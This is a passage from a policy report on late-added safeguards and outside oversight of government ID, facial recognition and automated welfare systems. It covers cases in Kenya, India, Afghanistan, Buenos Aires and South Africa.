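The halt also hurt people who had never asked for a digital ID. Officials had already configured the printing system for the new cards, so printing of ordinary ID cards stopped too. About 10,000 Kenyans apply for a card each day, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyans suffer huge ID card backlog*. By February 2024 the backlog had reached 600,000, roughly 60 days' worth of applications, as Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction* reports. Kenyan adults need an ID card to vote or open a bank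 account, so the delay was serious for anyone who had just turned 18.

Chigiti lifted the order that month on procedural grounds because he had learned of a similar case in the court's constitutional division, The Standard reported. In July a second judge halted the scheme at the request of the rights group Haki na Sheria (Muthoni, 2024, *High Court slams brakes on Maisha Namba rollout*). That order lasted until August (Diarra, 2026, *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*). Together, the two halts stopped the scheme for three to four months.

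The underlying cases moved much more slowly than the rollout. In March 2025 the court was still hearing evidence, and Tom Fisher of Privacy International asked it to order a proper impact assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Advocates pick privacy, inclusion holds in Kenya’s Maisha Namba digital ID system*. Meanwhile, the state produced more than 1.5 million cards in the first five months of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya moves to institutionalize trust as digital government services expands*. Biometric Update's *Kenya rolls out digital birth notification system tied to national ID reforms* reports that the state is also piloting a hospital scheme that gives newborns a number that will later connect to Maisha Namba. A judge who ruled against Maisha Namba now would face a much bigger backlog than in 2024.

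In early 2025 Ruto addressed the Nubians' original complaint by abolishing the extra vetting that had kept many people in border communities from getting cards. He then abolished the 300-shilling fee for first-time applicants. He made both changes by proclamation, without a court order. The lawyer Laura Bingham, who testified alongside Fisher, still thinks the system will deepen exclusion because it assumes that everyone can prove Kenyan nationality.

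### India legalises what it has already built

India also launched its system before passing a law to govern it, on a far larger scale. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issued the first Aadhaar number in September 2010 under an executive order. A parliamentary committee rejected the government's bill for the scheme in December 2011, but enrolment continued. By the time Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016, about a billion people had a number.

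Section 59 of India's Aadhaar Act validated everything UIDAI had done under the executive order, as if the Act had already existed. Parliament made the law retroactive to protect the state, whereas a judge in Kenya applied a new law retroactively to hold the state to account. The Act also let governments require Aadhaar for benefits, although the Supreme Court had ordered a year earlier that they could not.

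India's 2016 Aadhaar Act included safeguards. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) could use fingerprints and iris scans only to issue ID numbers and check identities. Anyone without a number was supposed to get "alternate and viable means of identification" when they claimed a benefit.

India's Supreme Court ruled on the Aadhaar Act, the law governing the national biometric ID system, in September 2018, eight years after the first ID number was issued. Four of the five judges upheld the Act but limited its use. Banks, phone companies and schools could no longer demand Aadhaar, and the state could keep records of identity checks for six months instead of five years. Welfare offices and the tax authority could still require it.

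Those limits changed daily life, because for months banks and phone companies had been pressing customers to link their accounts to Aadhaar or lose service. But the limits later weakened. In 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again for customers who volunteer it, and in January 2025 the government opened identity checks to private companies that offer services in the public interest. Customers can refuse, though someone who wants a phone line the same day may feel they have little choice.

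Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, the only dissenting judge, would have struck down the whole Aadhaar Act because the government had passed it as a budget measure, which denied the upper house a real vote. He proposed freezing the data for a year and then destroying it unless Parliament passed a valid law. The case was probably the last realistic chance to undo Aadhaar.

### An audit and a data law

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, published its performance audit of UIDAI in April 2022. The audit reported that UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates by November 2019, about 145 a day since the scheme began. Venkatanarayanan had warned the Kenyan judges about this kind of double enrolment. The cancelled numbers are a tiny fraction of 1.2 billion, but they include only the duplicates that UIDAI found.

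Other problems the audit found were harder to fix. UIDAI did not hold supporting documents for every number and could not say how many were missing. It also had no system for analysing why identity checks failed, so it could not tell a worn fingerprint from a broken scanner. In 2018–19, about 73% of the roughly 30 million biometric updates came from people who had paid to replace faulty records. An audit in 2011 could have made UIDAI collect the documents properly. By 2022, UIDAI could only ask people to bring them in again. Later that year it began urging anyone whose number was ten years old to do so, which left cardholders to give up time and pay bus fares for part of the repair.

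India's parliament passed a general data protection law in August 2023. The law does little about Aadhaar, because it lets state bodies use personal data without consent to provide benefits, and lets the government exempt any agency it names on grounds such as security and public order. Unlike companies, the state does not have to erase data it no longer needs, so people who think UIDAI has kept too much about them cannot use the law to make it delete anything.

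The rules that put India's data protection law into effect came in November 2025. They set up a Data Protection Board at once but gave organisations eighteen months, until May 2027, to comply with most duties. The Board has therefore had almost nothing to enforce, and it can't yet help someone with a wrong Aadhaar record. The government also appoints the Board's members, which is awkward because the Board would have to judge the government itself, the largest holder of personal data in the country.

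### The fallback at the counter

In 2016, India's Parliament passed a law promising people a way to prove their identity other than Aadhaar. Of India's safeguards, this one matters most to poor people, but it has often failed. Jharkhand later introduced a reform under which people without a linked Aadhaar number lost part of their food.

In one village in Andhra Pradesh, nearly 400 people could not collect rations because the shop's fingerprint device had broken, according to field reports by two researchers in IDR, an Indian publication on development. Local officials had no authority to override the system, and getting an answer from the state's IT staff took months. A fallback rule set out what people were entitled to, but the shop had no way to apply it.

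The researchers also describe a 17-year-old they call Ganesh. His Aadhaar record had his photograph but someone else's name, father's name and date of birth. A college refused to admit him. His grandmother, a day labourer, travelled up to 120 kilometres to get the record corrected, but officials would change only one field at a time. They then asked for a notice in the official gazette, which the family could not manage. He was still out of education when the researchers wrote.

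Errors also spread between databases more easily than corrections do. One worker lost his place in the rural jobs scheme because its database listed him as dead, even though he still collected his rations in person every month. If the error had been in his Aadhaar record, correcting it would not have restored his job card, and he would have had to visit the bank and the jobs office separately. A rule that lets people correct their data therefore achieves much less if it is introduced after several agencies have copied the data.

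### The databases left in Afghanistan

Courts can still restrain the governments of Kenya and India, but when the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, the Taliban took over systems that the United States and other donors had helped to build. MIT Technology Review reported that month that one of them, which handled pay for the army and police, held about half a million records. Each had at least 40 pieces of information, including the names of relatives and of the tribal elders who had vouched for a recruit. A person who had worked on the system knew of no policy for deleting records, even if the Taliban took over.

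Journalists and researchers have documented the biometric systems left behind better than the Taliban's use of them. The Intercept reported that the Taliban had seized American handheld devices that scan irises and fingerprints, though one of its sources doubted that the Taliban could read the data without more equipment. Human Rights Watch concluded in March 2022 that the Taliban controlled several of the systems and may already have used the data against opponents in some cases. This evidence does not prove that a biometric match led to a particular killing. The Taliban could also identify people who had worked for the old government through informers and neighbours, so it would be hard to tell how much a database contributed.

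The risk to the data itself is easier to prove. The New York Times reported that in 2022 German security researchers bought a used American biometric device on eBay for $68. It held the unencrypted names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq.

Few states fall to an insurgency, so Afghanistan isn't a guide to every ID scheme, but it does show which protections depend on the people in power wanting them. A court ruling, a regulator or a promise about use would have protected nobody after the Taliban took over in August 2021. Only data that the state had never collected, or had already destroyed, was safe. People can't replace their fingerprints as they would a stolen password.

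### What arrived late and still worked

| Safeguard | When it came | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No DNA or GPS coordinates | Kenya, ten months after enrolment began | Closed off a power the government had said it would not use |
| Limits on who can demand the ID | India, eight years after the first number | Stopped banks and phone companies, until later laws loosened the limits |
| Shorter storage of identity-check records | India, eight years after | Reduced what the state may keep about each check |
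| Another way to prove identity | India, more than five years after | Often failed where local staff could not override the system |
| End of extra vetting for minorities | Kenya, about six years after | Removed one barrier, but applicants still have to prove nationality |
| Impact assessment | Kenya, more than two and a half years after | The ministry did it, too late to affect what it collected |
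| Deletion of the state's biometric data | Neither country | None |

Most of the rules that worked when added after launch told an official or a company to stop asking for something. Such rules take little effort to follow, and people notice when someone breaks them. A fallback is harder to add because someone at each counter needs the authority and the means to use it. Where the person in charge has both, a fallback added late can also work, as it did for Covid vaccination in Uganda.

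Deletion is technically possible. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in return for cryptocurrency, to delete the data it had collected, partly because it had not done an adequate impact assessment. Katiba Institute, which also brought that case, later welcomed the deletion. The court had not ordered deletion in the Huduma Namba case, despite the same omission under the same Act. Katiba had not asked for it in 2020, and deletion would also have had different practical effects. No public service relied on Worldcoin's scans, so deleting them harmed nobody, while a state that deletes its population register has to find another way to issue IDs.

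Dependence is even harder to reverse. Under a 2019 change to the Aadhaar Act, people who enrolled as children can cancel their numbers within six months of turning 18, but other adults cannot. Those who cancel would still need a number to file a tax return or claim most benefits, so very few can realistically use the right.

This weakens the case for deploying first, at least for biometric registers. Decisions about what to collect, how long to keep it and who else may copy it have to come before enrolment. A ministry should also keep producing the old cards until the new ones have survived their first court case. If Kenya had done that in 2023, Chigiti's order would have paused the new system without leaving 600,000 people waiting for an ID.

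## Can oversight make police facial recognition acceptable?

Kenyan judges halted their government's ID scheme for a few months at a time, but a police face recognition system that a Buenos Aires judge suspended in April 2022 was still off in August 2026. Police had used it to find fugitives on the street, and the rules let them search only for people on a national list of court warrants. An examiner who inspected the servers in 2022 found thousands of names that weren't on the lists the court had given him.

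### From a warrant to a stop

Buenos Aires launched its facial recognition system on 25 April 2019. The mayor said police would use it only to look for fugitives (Abel, 2026, *Controles al reconocimiento facial*). Danaide installed the system, reportedly with software from the Russian firm NtechLab (Biometric Update, *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court*). The city rented a licence and had no access to the source code.

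When a judge inspected the police monitoring centre in November 2021, officials explained how the facial recognition system worked. The trial judgment, Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4's *Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino* (2022), records their answers.

Every morning at seven, the system collected the latest changes to the warrant list, which served as its *watchlist*. It sent each new ID number to the national population registry, which returned a photograph. The software measured the face in the photograph and the faces on live video, and scored how similar they were. If a score passed a set threshold, the software raised an alert, and an officer at the centre radioed a colleague nearby. The colleague stopped the person, checked their identity and asked the court that had issued the warrant whether to make an arrest. The city could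 run the software on 300 of its 9,500 cameras at once and move it between cameras for large events.

False alerts add up because the software compares every passer-by with everyone on the list. Suppose 100,000 people walk past the cameras in a day and the list has 40,000 names, which makes four billion comparisons. If the software wrongly matches two strangers only once in a billion comparisons, it raises about four false alerts a day. If two real fugitives also pass and it flags both, four of the six alerts are wrong. Requiring a closer match would reduce false alerts but miss more fugitives. Doubling the list would double the false alerts.

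In the best-documented wrong stops in Buenos Aires, the software recognised the right face, but a court had attached the warrant to the wrong ID number. In June 2019 police stopped a man at an underground station over an armed robbery case from 2002. They took his fingerprints and photograph and kept him for more than three hours. Another man, stopped that May, had a different surname from the person the court wanted. The city's Ombudsman reported the mistake to the police and the registry, but the warrant was still listed against his ID number six months later.

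No threshold can prevent errors like the one that led police to hold a man for three hours. The police ministry told the court that it had recorded no detentions from false positives, and blamed mistaken arrests on the warrant list. In October 2020 the national registry stopped sharing the list to clean it up, and the number of records fell from 46,000 to 33,000. The police had already used the uncleaned list for almost a year.

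The plaintiffs counted 141 wrong identifications among 1,648 people detained, or about one in twelve, according to Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023). They also argued that the system was only 54% effective, because it had produced 3,059 alerts and 1,648 detentions. The 54% figure is much less reliable, because the count of alerts ends in August 2019 and the count of detentions in October, and one stop in front of a camera could set off several alerts.

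### What the examiner found

The Argentine Observatory of Computer Law (ODIA) and the Centre for Legal and Social Studies (CELS), two civil society groups, brought the main case. Judge Roberto Gallardo asked the national justice ministry who was on the warrant list, and asked the population registry which people the city had requested data on. The warrant list had about 40,000 names. The city had made 9.9 million queries to the registry, about 250 for every name on the list. CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023) puts the number of people affected at 7.5 million.

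Gallardo suspended the system and had the airport police seize its data. La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento facial* quotes him as calling the city's conduct "illegitimate and arbitrary". The security minister replied that the queries had nothing to do with face recognition. He may have been partly right, because the city had a single connection to the registry, whose log recorded whom the city had asked about but not why.

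The July 2022 examination of the servers is stronger evidence. The examiner checked two files against the warrant list. The file of daily updates contained 7,414 ID numbers that were not on the list, and the search engine's own table contained 8,045. The judge who ruled on the case added the two and concluded that police had loaded 15,459 people into the search engine without a warrant, a number most accounts repeat. But the first file fed the second, so many people were probably in both, and the real number could be as low as 8,045.

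Even some of those people may have been legitimate targets. The justice ministry supplied two versions of the list, one from launch day and one from later. If the examiner had only those two, anyone whose warrant began in mid-2019 and ended in 2020 would be missing from both. The update file came from the warrant list itself, which makes this more likely.

Other findings don't depend on the count. The search engine contained 84 records labelled "Interpol", although the rules barred the police from adding anyone outside the list without a court order. Some had photographs with the watermark of Peru's identity registry. Officials had told the judge that nobody could load a name by hand, but the examiner concluded that somebody probably had. The judge found that none of the 17 accounts with administrator rights could be traced to a real person. The city said it had switched the system off in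 April 2020, but the examiner found occasional use until that December.

Someone had also deleted the records of 356 people from the search engine. The database numbered its records automatically, so a gap in the numbers meant someone had deleted a record by hand. Nobody can now tell who those people were or why the police were looking for them. The city challenged the examiner's report, but an appeal court upheld the ruling based on it.

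### The checks that existed on paper

Buenos Aires had more rules on police facial recognition than most cities. The security ministry launched the system by resolution, and the city's legislature passed a law on it a year and a half later, in 2020.

| Check | What the city's rules provided | What the judge found |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | An audit of the system and, from 2020, yearly technical data | It signed the audit agreement almost 11 months after launch, and the ministry never sent the yearly data |
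| Committee of the legislature | Five members to monitor video surveillance | The legislature had not formed it |
| Public register | An entry for every surveillance system and database | No entry for face recognition |
| Impact assessment | No explicit duty, though national guidance recommended one | The ministry could not show one |

The ministry's internal auditor had played no part either. Officials said they had run tests before launch to reduce errors, but never showed the court any results.

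In September 2022 Judge Elena Liberatori, who had taken over after the city got Gallardo removed from the case, ruled the launch unconstitutional. She faulted the premature launch more than the system itself, and allowed a restart only with a working committee and an Ombudsman able to do its job. The appeal court agreed in April 2023. CELS reports that the court also required a study of whether the system treats people differently based on their personal features, and public reporting on how it works.

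Buenos Aires never restarted its facial recognition system. In February 2024 a court kept it off because the city and its critics had not agreed on how to audit it, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. The city's conditions for lawful use have therefore amounted to a ban for longer than the police used the system.

The ruling applied only to this system, though. Gallardo's suspension explicitly left the city's other video surveillance running, including software that searches stored footage. Costa notes in *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos* that the appeal ruling left untouched how the city had bought the software and the professional secrecy around it. Brodersen (2025) reports in *Reconocimiento facial* that several provinces have since adopted similar systems.

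The national security ministry spent at least 1.2 million dollars on surveillance technology in 2024 and 2025, according to Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026). It bought drones, a tool for collecting data from social media, and a licence for Clearview AI, an American service that searches billions of face images taken from the internet. A fugitives-only rule offers little protection there, because the database already includes people no court has named. When Amnesty asked about face recognition, the ministry gave a partial answer and withheld the rest on national security grounds.

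### Police forces with looser limits

Delhi's police acquired face recognition in 2018, when India had no data protection law. They bought it from Innefu Labs and relied on a High Court order in a case about missing children, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. The police told the court that year that the system's accuracy was 2%. The Indian Express reported that they used it in December 2019 to screen the crowd at a rally held by the prime minister. In March 2020 the home minister told parliament that the system had identified more than 1,100 people involved in riots in the city. India now has a data protection law, but the government can exempt the police from it.

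Reuters reported in 2019 that Uganda's police had bought a $126 million camera network with facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei. Uganda passed a data protection law the same year that lets the state collect personal data without consent to prevent or investigate crime. The office that enforces the law did not open until 2021. In November 2020, police said they had used the cameras to find people to arrest after protests over the detention of Bobi Wine, an opposition presidential candidate.

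Both forces may have stayed within the law, which makes their cases harder than the one in Buenos Aires. An outsider with full access to Delhi's logs would have found searches for protesters but no rule against such searches. Mass biometric surveillance is common among the 35 countries where Adams and colleagues found credible reports of unacceptable uses of AI.

### The case for a ban

Amnesty wants governments to ban face recognition for mass surveillance and any police use of it to identify people, because it considers the technology inherently incompatible with human rights law.

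The main reason to doubt that oversight can make live facial recognition acceptable is its scale. Judges and logs can control who is on a watchlist, but a live system has to scan everyone who walks past, even if the police are looking for a single murderer. Buenos Aires told a court that its software kept an image only when it found a match. Someone who thinks an instantly discarded scan does no harm will find the scale argument weak. Still, the public would have to trust the police that the software really discards the scans, and the Buenos Aires police told a judge several untrue things about their system.

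Secrecy makes that trust harder. The city does not publish its cameras' locations and has refused requests to disclose them on security grounds, so Amnesty and other groups had to use Google Street View to map the cameras around the national Congress.

There is also evidence that surveillance puts people off protesting. Amnesty interviewed 21 journalists, activists, pensioners and young people in Buenos Aires in late 2025. Some said they now went to fewer protests or were more careful about what they posted. The sample was small, and Amnesty chose people for their involvement in public life, including four from its own youth group, so the interviews can't show how common the effect is. The city's live face recognition had also been off for more than three years by then. People were reacting to drones, cameras, police violence and the monitoring of social media, and a ban on face recognition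 would remove only part of that.

The last argument is that formal oversight makes a bad system look respectable. The city defended its system in court by citing its agreement with the Ombudsman, an ISO 9001 quality management certificate, and an audit agreement with a university. The city had signed the university agreement two years after launch, when the system was already off, and never produced a final report. Liberatori gave that agreement no weight, but a minister could have cited the same three documents at a press conference and probably convinced many people.

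But the rules also gave her something to enforce. The extra names in Buenos Aires were illegal because the law limited the system to fugitives. Without that limit, adding them would have been a policy choice, as it was in Delhi.

### The case for regulated use

The security minister said the system had taken more than 2,000 criminals off the streets, and Brazilian authorities report arrests from face matches at sports events. Some of those people were probably dangerous, but the Argentine warrant list also includes people who failed to appear in court and people whose whereabouts a judge wants to know, so the minister's total is weak evidence about serious crime. The court asked criminal judges whether the system had helped them. Most of those who answered had not used it or had no records, and only three called it useful.

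Missing children are the hardest case for supporters of a ban. The minister told the court about a missing child who might have taken a train into the city. An ombudsman and then a juvenile judge asked the police to search for the child's face, but officials refused because they had no procedure for adding a minor to the list. The child was later found without the search. A rule that let a judge approve a search for one face for a few days would have allowed this search without giving police a general power. Without such a limit, police can extend the technology to other uses. In Delhi, police acquired a tool to find missing children and were scanning crowds with it within two years.

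Supporters can also argue that software leaves records, whereas an officer who stops people on a hunch may leave none. Query logs did expose the police in Buenos Aires, but the most important one belonged to the national population registry, which the city did not control. Someone had deleted records from the police's own database, and nobody could trace its administrators. Even the registry's log went unread for almost three years, although anyone there could have noticed that the city was making millions of queries for a list of 40,000 people.

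Prosecutors told the trial court that the misuse found by the examiner did not make the rules themselves invalid. That is a fair legal distinction, but the misuse continued because nobody was monitoring the system, so regulated use is only as good as its oversight. A short watchlist of people suspected of serious violence, approved by a judge and checked by an outsider, seems defensible only because its harms would be small and visible. In a country where no court or auditor can inspect the police's servers, a ban is the safer rule.

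### Checks that only the police need

The seven safeguards proposed earlier would apply to police systems too, but three more follow from these cases.

Each watchlist entry should carry a court order number and an expiry date, and the registry should refuse to send a photograph without them. That would have automatically blocked most improper searches in Buenos Aires. When a court withdraws a warrant or the police learn that it names the wrong person, the entry should be deleted the same day. How the city handles the photographs also matters. Its agreement with the registry required it to destroy data it no longer needed, with a registry official as witness, according to Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023).

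An outsider should hold and read the log of police searches. Each entry should record the officer's name and the reason for the search, which the Argentine registry's log did not. The police should not be able to edit the log. The outsider could start by checking each month whether the number of people searched for matches the number of court orders.

The police should publish how many alerts the system raised, how many people they stopped and arrested, and how many of the stops were mistakes. Mistakes have to include correct matches to wrong warrants, or a force can report zero errors, as Buenos Aires did. The police should also publish how long people were held and break the errors down by sex, age and skin colour. An outside reviewer could check these figures against the system's log and complaints from people who were stopped.

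## Who can check a system when no regulator does?

Someone outside the police has to read the police's search logs, and many countries have no data protection authority that could do it. Courts, state auditors, independent evaluators and funders have sometimes examined government software instead. How much they achieve depends on who can start the check, what the checker gets to see, and whether the ministry has to act on the result.

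### South Africa's automated grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who had no income during the pandemic. It first paid 350 rand a month and now pays 370 (about 23 dollars) to around 8 million people. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online. Software at the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) decides who qualifies and checks everyone again each month.

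The software runs two checks. One searches government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, for signs that the applicant has other support. The other checks with the applicant's bank how much money came into the account that month, and the agency refuses anyone who received more than 624 rand. If the two results disagree, the bank check overrides the database check.

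Both checks make predictable mistakes. People's names stay in the unemployment and student aid databases after the payments stop. The bank check counts every deposit as income, whatever it was for. If a woman with no income receives 700 rand from her brother to buy medicine for their mother, SASSA refuses her the grant that month.

In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. Judge Leonard Twala ruled for them on most points in the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and Twala thought it absurd to expect grant applicants to keep the government's own records up to date. SASSA had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports.

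Twala declared both checks invalid. He defined income as money that arrives regularly from work, business or investments, so the brother's 700 rand would no longer count. He also ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices and to let people bring new evidence to an appeal. The agency was failing each month to pay 10% to 15% of the people it had approved, and he gave it four months to produce a plan to fix this.

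He did all this without anyone testing the software, relying on the state's own concessions and on uncontradicted sworn statements from people SASSA had refused. In the Dutch SyRI case, too, the court ruled against a system that nobody had inspected.

South African courts can also make a government explain its policies. Twala relied on an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that an agency whose social policy is challenged must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and its reasons. The state complained that the plaintiffs had avoided the usual review procedure, which would have let it produce a full record. Twala answered that the state had filed several rounds of affidavits and had plenty of time to give its reasons. The state's complaint was weak, but a full record might have helped the plaintiffs by showing what SASSA knew about its error rate when it wrote the rules.

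### A third refused in error, and 99% of appeals

The best-known estimate of that error rate comes from a 2021 report by SALDRU, a South African research unit, and a Treasury team. The unemployment data was one to two years old, and people often move in and out of work, so the report estimated that 35% of eligible people (4.5 million of 13 million) were wrongly rejected, which is an exclusion error.

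*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Jason Brickhill, the plaintiffs' lawyer, gave the court a similar number on 25 August 2026. He said that database errors might be as high as 33%, and that a third of applicants were therefore wrongly excluded. A third of applicants is not the same as a third of eligible people, because many applicants don't qualify. The 2021 estimate is also older than the rules that made the bank check decisive, so it is weak evidence of how often SASSA is wrong today. The agency could find out by interviewing a random sample of the people it refuses.

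Brickhill also told the judges that people lodge about a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them, which he called "a massive red flag". That rate mostly shows that the appeal was not a real check. The rules barred people from submitting anything they had not included in their application, so the tribunal looked at much the same data again. A person whom the software had wrongly refused would usually lose just like someone it had rightly refused, so the rate does not establish whether SASSA's refusals were mostly right or wrong. The state conceded in the High Court that the process was too narrow.

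Herman van Eeden, for the social development department and SASSA, argued that the system holds about 15 million people and that putting humans into the process would cause "administrative paralysis", according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). That is a reasonable worry if officials have to examine every case every month, but reviewing only the appeals would be a much smaller job. Spending ten minutes on each of a million appeals would take about 1,000 full-time staff a month. That is expensive but possible, and the number of appeals would probably fall if SASSA stopped counting gifts as income.

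### What accuracy would cost

The National Treasury's main argument is cost, and it told the High Court that ignoring loans and gifts could add up to 60 billion rand a year to the grant. In the appeal, its lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, said the wider changes would cost at least 93 billion rand. Roberts's report of the hearing gives an upper figure of 109 billion, and allAfrica's gives 139 billion. Even the lowest of these figures would be a large increase on the roughly 250 billion rand the state spends each year on all social grants.

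Most of that money would pay for a larger grant and a higher income limit, and Twala's order did not set an amount for either. Brickhill pointed out that the 20-rand rise in 2024 cost only about 2 billion rand a year. Twala thought the state's estimates were highly speculative.

Correcting errors would cost money even if the grant stayed the same. If SASSA still wrongly refuses 4.5 million people, paying each of them 370 rand a month would cost about 20 billion rand a year, or 8% of the grants budget. The Treasury is therefore right that accuracy is expensive, but its argument also means that the government balances its budget partly through the software's mistakes, which deny grants to people nobody voted to exclude.

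Brickhill answered that a government that wants fewer recipients should change the criteria openly. South Africa did this in April 2022, when it cut the income limit from 595 to 350 rand, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. Black Sash, a civil society organisation, sued that June, and the government settled by raising the limit to 624 rand. People could see the lower limit and organise against it within weeks, which is much harder to do with an error in a database.

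(Some accounts attribute that fall in approvals to automation. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley links it to the online process. But the income limit fell in the same month, so the numbers can't separate the two.)

Marcus also argued that Twala had intruded on decisions that belong to the government. This objection is serious when judges set the value of a grant, which Twala mostly avoided by asking for a plan. It is weaker when a judge forbids checks that the state admits are inaccurate.

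### Still waiting for a judgment

The appeal judges seemed sceptical of the online-only rule. Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices could not help people who cannot afford a phone, and Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown, when online applications had made sense. The state replied that its offices now have self-help kiosks. Brickhill said that only some offices had them.

The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation whose legal director is Gaffley, joined the case as a friend of the court, an outsider whom the judges allow to make legal arguments. It wanted the court to rule that anyone a computer refuses survival support must get individual reasons they can understand. Gaertner's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* describes the centre's argument that automation without safeguards can discriminate against poor people. If the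 judges adopt the argument, it could apply to other automated decisions in South Africa.

The court had not ruled by 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). SASSA was still running its monthly bank checks when the case was heard in August, nineteen months after Twala declared them invalid. The case has also delayed the policy meant to replace the grant. The department says the policy is ready for Cabinet, but the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment.

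A court can therefore do more than any other substitute for a regulator, but a case may take years, and someone has to bring it. The woman whose brother sent her 700 rand would have had little chance of bringing this case alone. Two organisations and a public-interest law firm brought it for her and millions of others.

### Kenya's auditor reads the contract

Kenya's Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, can act without waiting for a lawsuit. The constitution requires the office to audit every body that receives public money and confirm whether it spent the money lawfully and effectively. Gathungu can also summon witnesses. The audit for the year to June 2024 covered the technology contract behind the Social Health Authority, the insurer whose formula overestimates the incomes of many poor households.

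The health ministry had agreed to a system worth about 104 billion shillings, or roughly 800 million dollars. It chose the supplier without competition, and the purchase was in neither its budget nor its procurement plan. The Standard's *How govt broke the law when setting up SHA* adds that the auditors found no defined scope of work and no agreement on payments.

The contract's terms are as worrying as its price. The Star reported that the consortium keeps the system, its components and the intellectual property, while the state eventually gets only the infrastructure. The contract also bars the government from developing a competing system. The consortium collects 2.5% of members' contributions and 5% of hospitals' claims. Payments under the contract are projected at about 111 billion shillings over ten years. Of the 7,800 shillings the authority asked Peris Nduta to pay for a year's cover,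 195 would go to the consortium.

Eastleigh Voice's *Ruto's government has no control over Sh104bn SHA system it procured* describes a clause that restricts the government's access to the system and control over it. Disputes go to arbitration in London. A ministry that signs such terms has given up much of what the minimum safeguards require. It can't easily show the software to an outside tester, and leaving the contract would be hard because it has agreed not to build a replacement.

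President William Ruto disputes part of this. In August 2026 he said that the government had not bought the technology outright and that investors own the equipment, according to Tongola's *Ruto denies Sh104bn SHA technology contract*. That may be a fair answer to anyone who thinks the state paid 104 billion shillings upfront, but it does not reduce the control problem, since on his account the state does not own the equipment either.

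Gathungu had access that journalists and campaigners lacked, including to a contract that The Star called tightly guarded. But the auditor can do little beyond reporting. Capital FM's *Auditor General Exposes Sh104B SHA Scandal, Urges Parliament to Act* describes how members of a Senate committee complained in March 2025 that the audits did not recommend prosecutions, and Gathungu replied that acting on the findings was Parliament's job. One senator wanted Parliament to cancel the contract. Ruto was still defending the arrangement seventeen months later.

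Gathungu writes in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor-General's Summary Report on National Government 2023/2024* (2025) that follow-up on audits is ineffective and most problems return the next year. The finance minister may penalise bodies that ignore the auditor, but the office says the government has not applied the necessary sanctions. The law gives public bodies three months to submit their accounts, which leaves the auditors only three of the six months the constitution allows for the audit. The office has to cover more than 9,000 secondary schools and nearly 400 hospitals as well as the ministries.

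Officials can also withhold records from auditors. In August 2026 Kenya's procurement regulator named 20 public institutions that had not cooperated with its audits, including Kenyatta National Hospital, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Without the records, it could not tell whether their purchases were legal.

The reported findings on the health contract cover how the ministry bought the system and who controls it, but not whether the premiums are right. The Dutch auditors who tested nine algorithms had a similar mandate to check public spending, so an auditor's office can do this work if it has the staff. In Kenya, journalists were the first to check the premiums.

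### Evaluators have to ask

Independent evaluators can have the technical skill an auditor's office lacks, but they have no right to access the systems they want to check. Lack of access stopped Amnesty International's audit of Samagra Vedika, Telangana's record-matching software.

An auditor could test that kind of software without its code, using only the lists of names and the links to cars. They could draw 1,000 people at random from those the software had linked to a car, visit them and count how many own one. A second sample, of people it had cleared, would show how many car owners it missed. The field recheck that India's Supreme Court ordered was a rough version of the first test.

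Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) work at Eticas, which sells algorithmic audits and has a nonprofit foundation. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, they call the idea of AI as an impenetrable black box largely a myth, because an evaluator can learn most of what matters about a system from how it affected people. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, for example, used the published method of a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta to find that its training data was contaminated. LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural jobs scheme and broke down the delays by caste.

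Each of these teams, like the journalists who rebuilt Kenya's formula, depended on information they could get without the state's cooperation. Telangana published no comparable information.

### How few audits there are

Eticas tried to count the published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia over the past decade. It found fewer than 20, or between 10 and 15 on a stricter definition. Researchers had documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Eticas found no full published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

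Dividing 20 by 234 does not give a valid audit rate. The 20 audits come from several regions and include Indian studies of commercial face and speech recognition, while the 234 systems are all in one region, and nobody knows how many are still running. The count of audits also leaves out investigative journalism, so it misses the reconstruction of Kenya's formula, which is more thorough than some formal audits. A university lab in Chile has published case summaries on more than a dozen public systems, which Eticas classes as assessments because they are not full audit reports. The true amount of scrutiny is therefore somewhat higher than the count, though still tiny. By comparison, Britain alone had 524 firms selling services for checking AI in 2024.

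The number of audits completed but withheld from the public is harder to estimate. Eticas completed three audits of deployed systems in Latin America, and the clients published only one.

### An audit that nobody released

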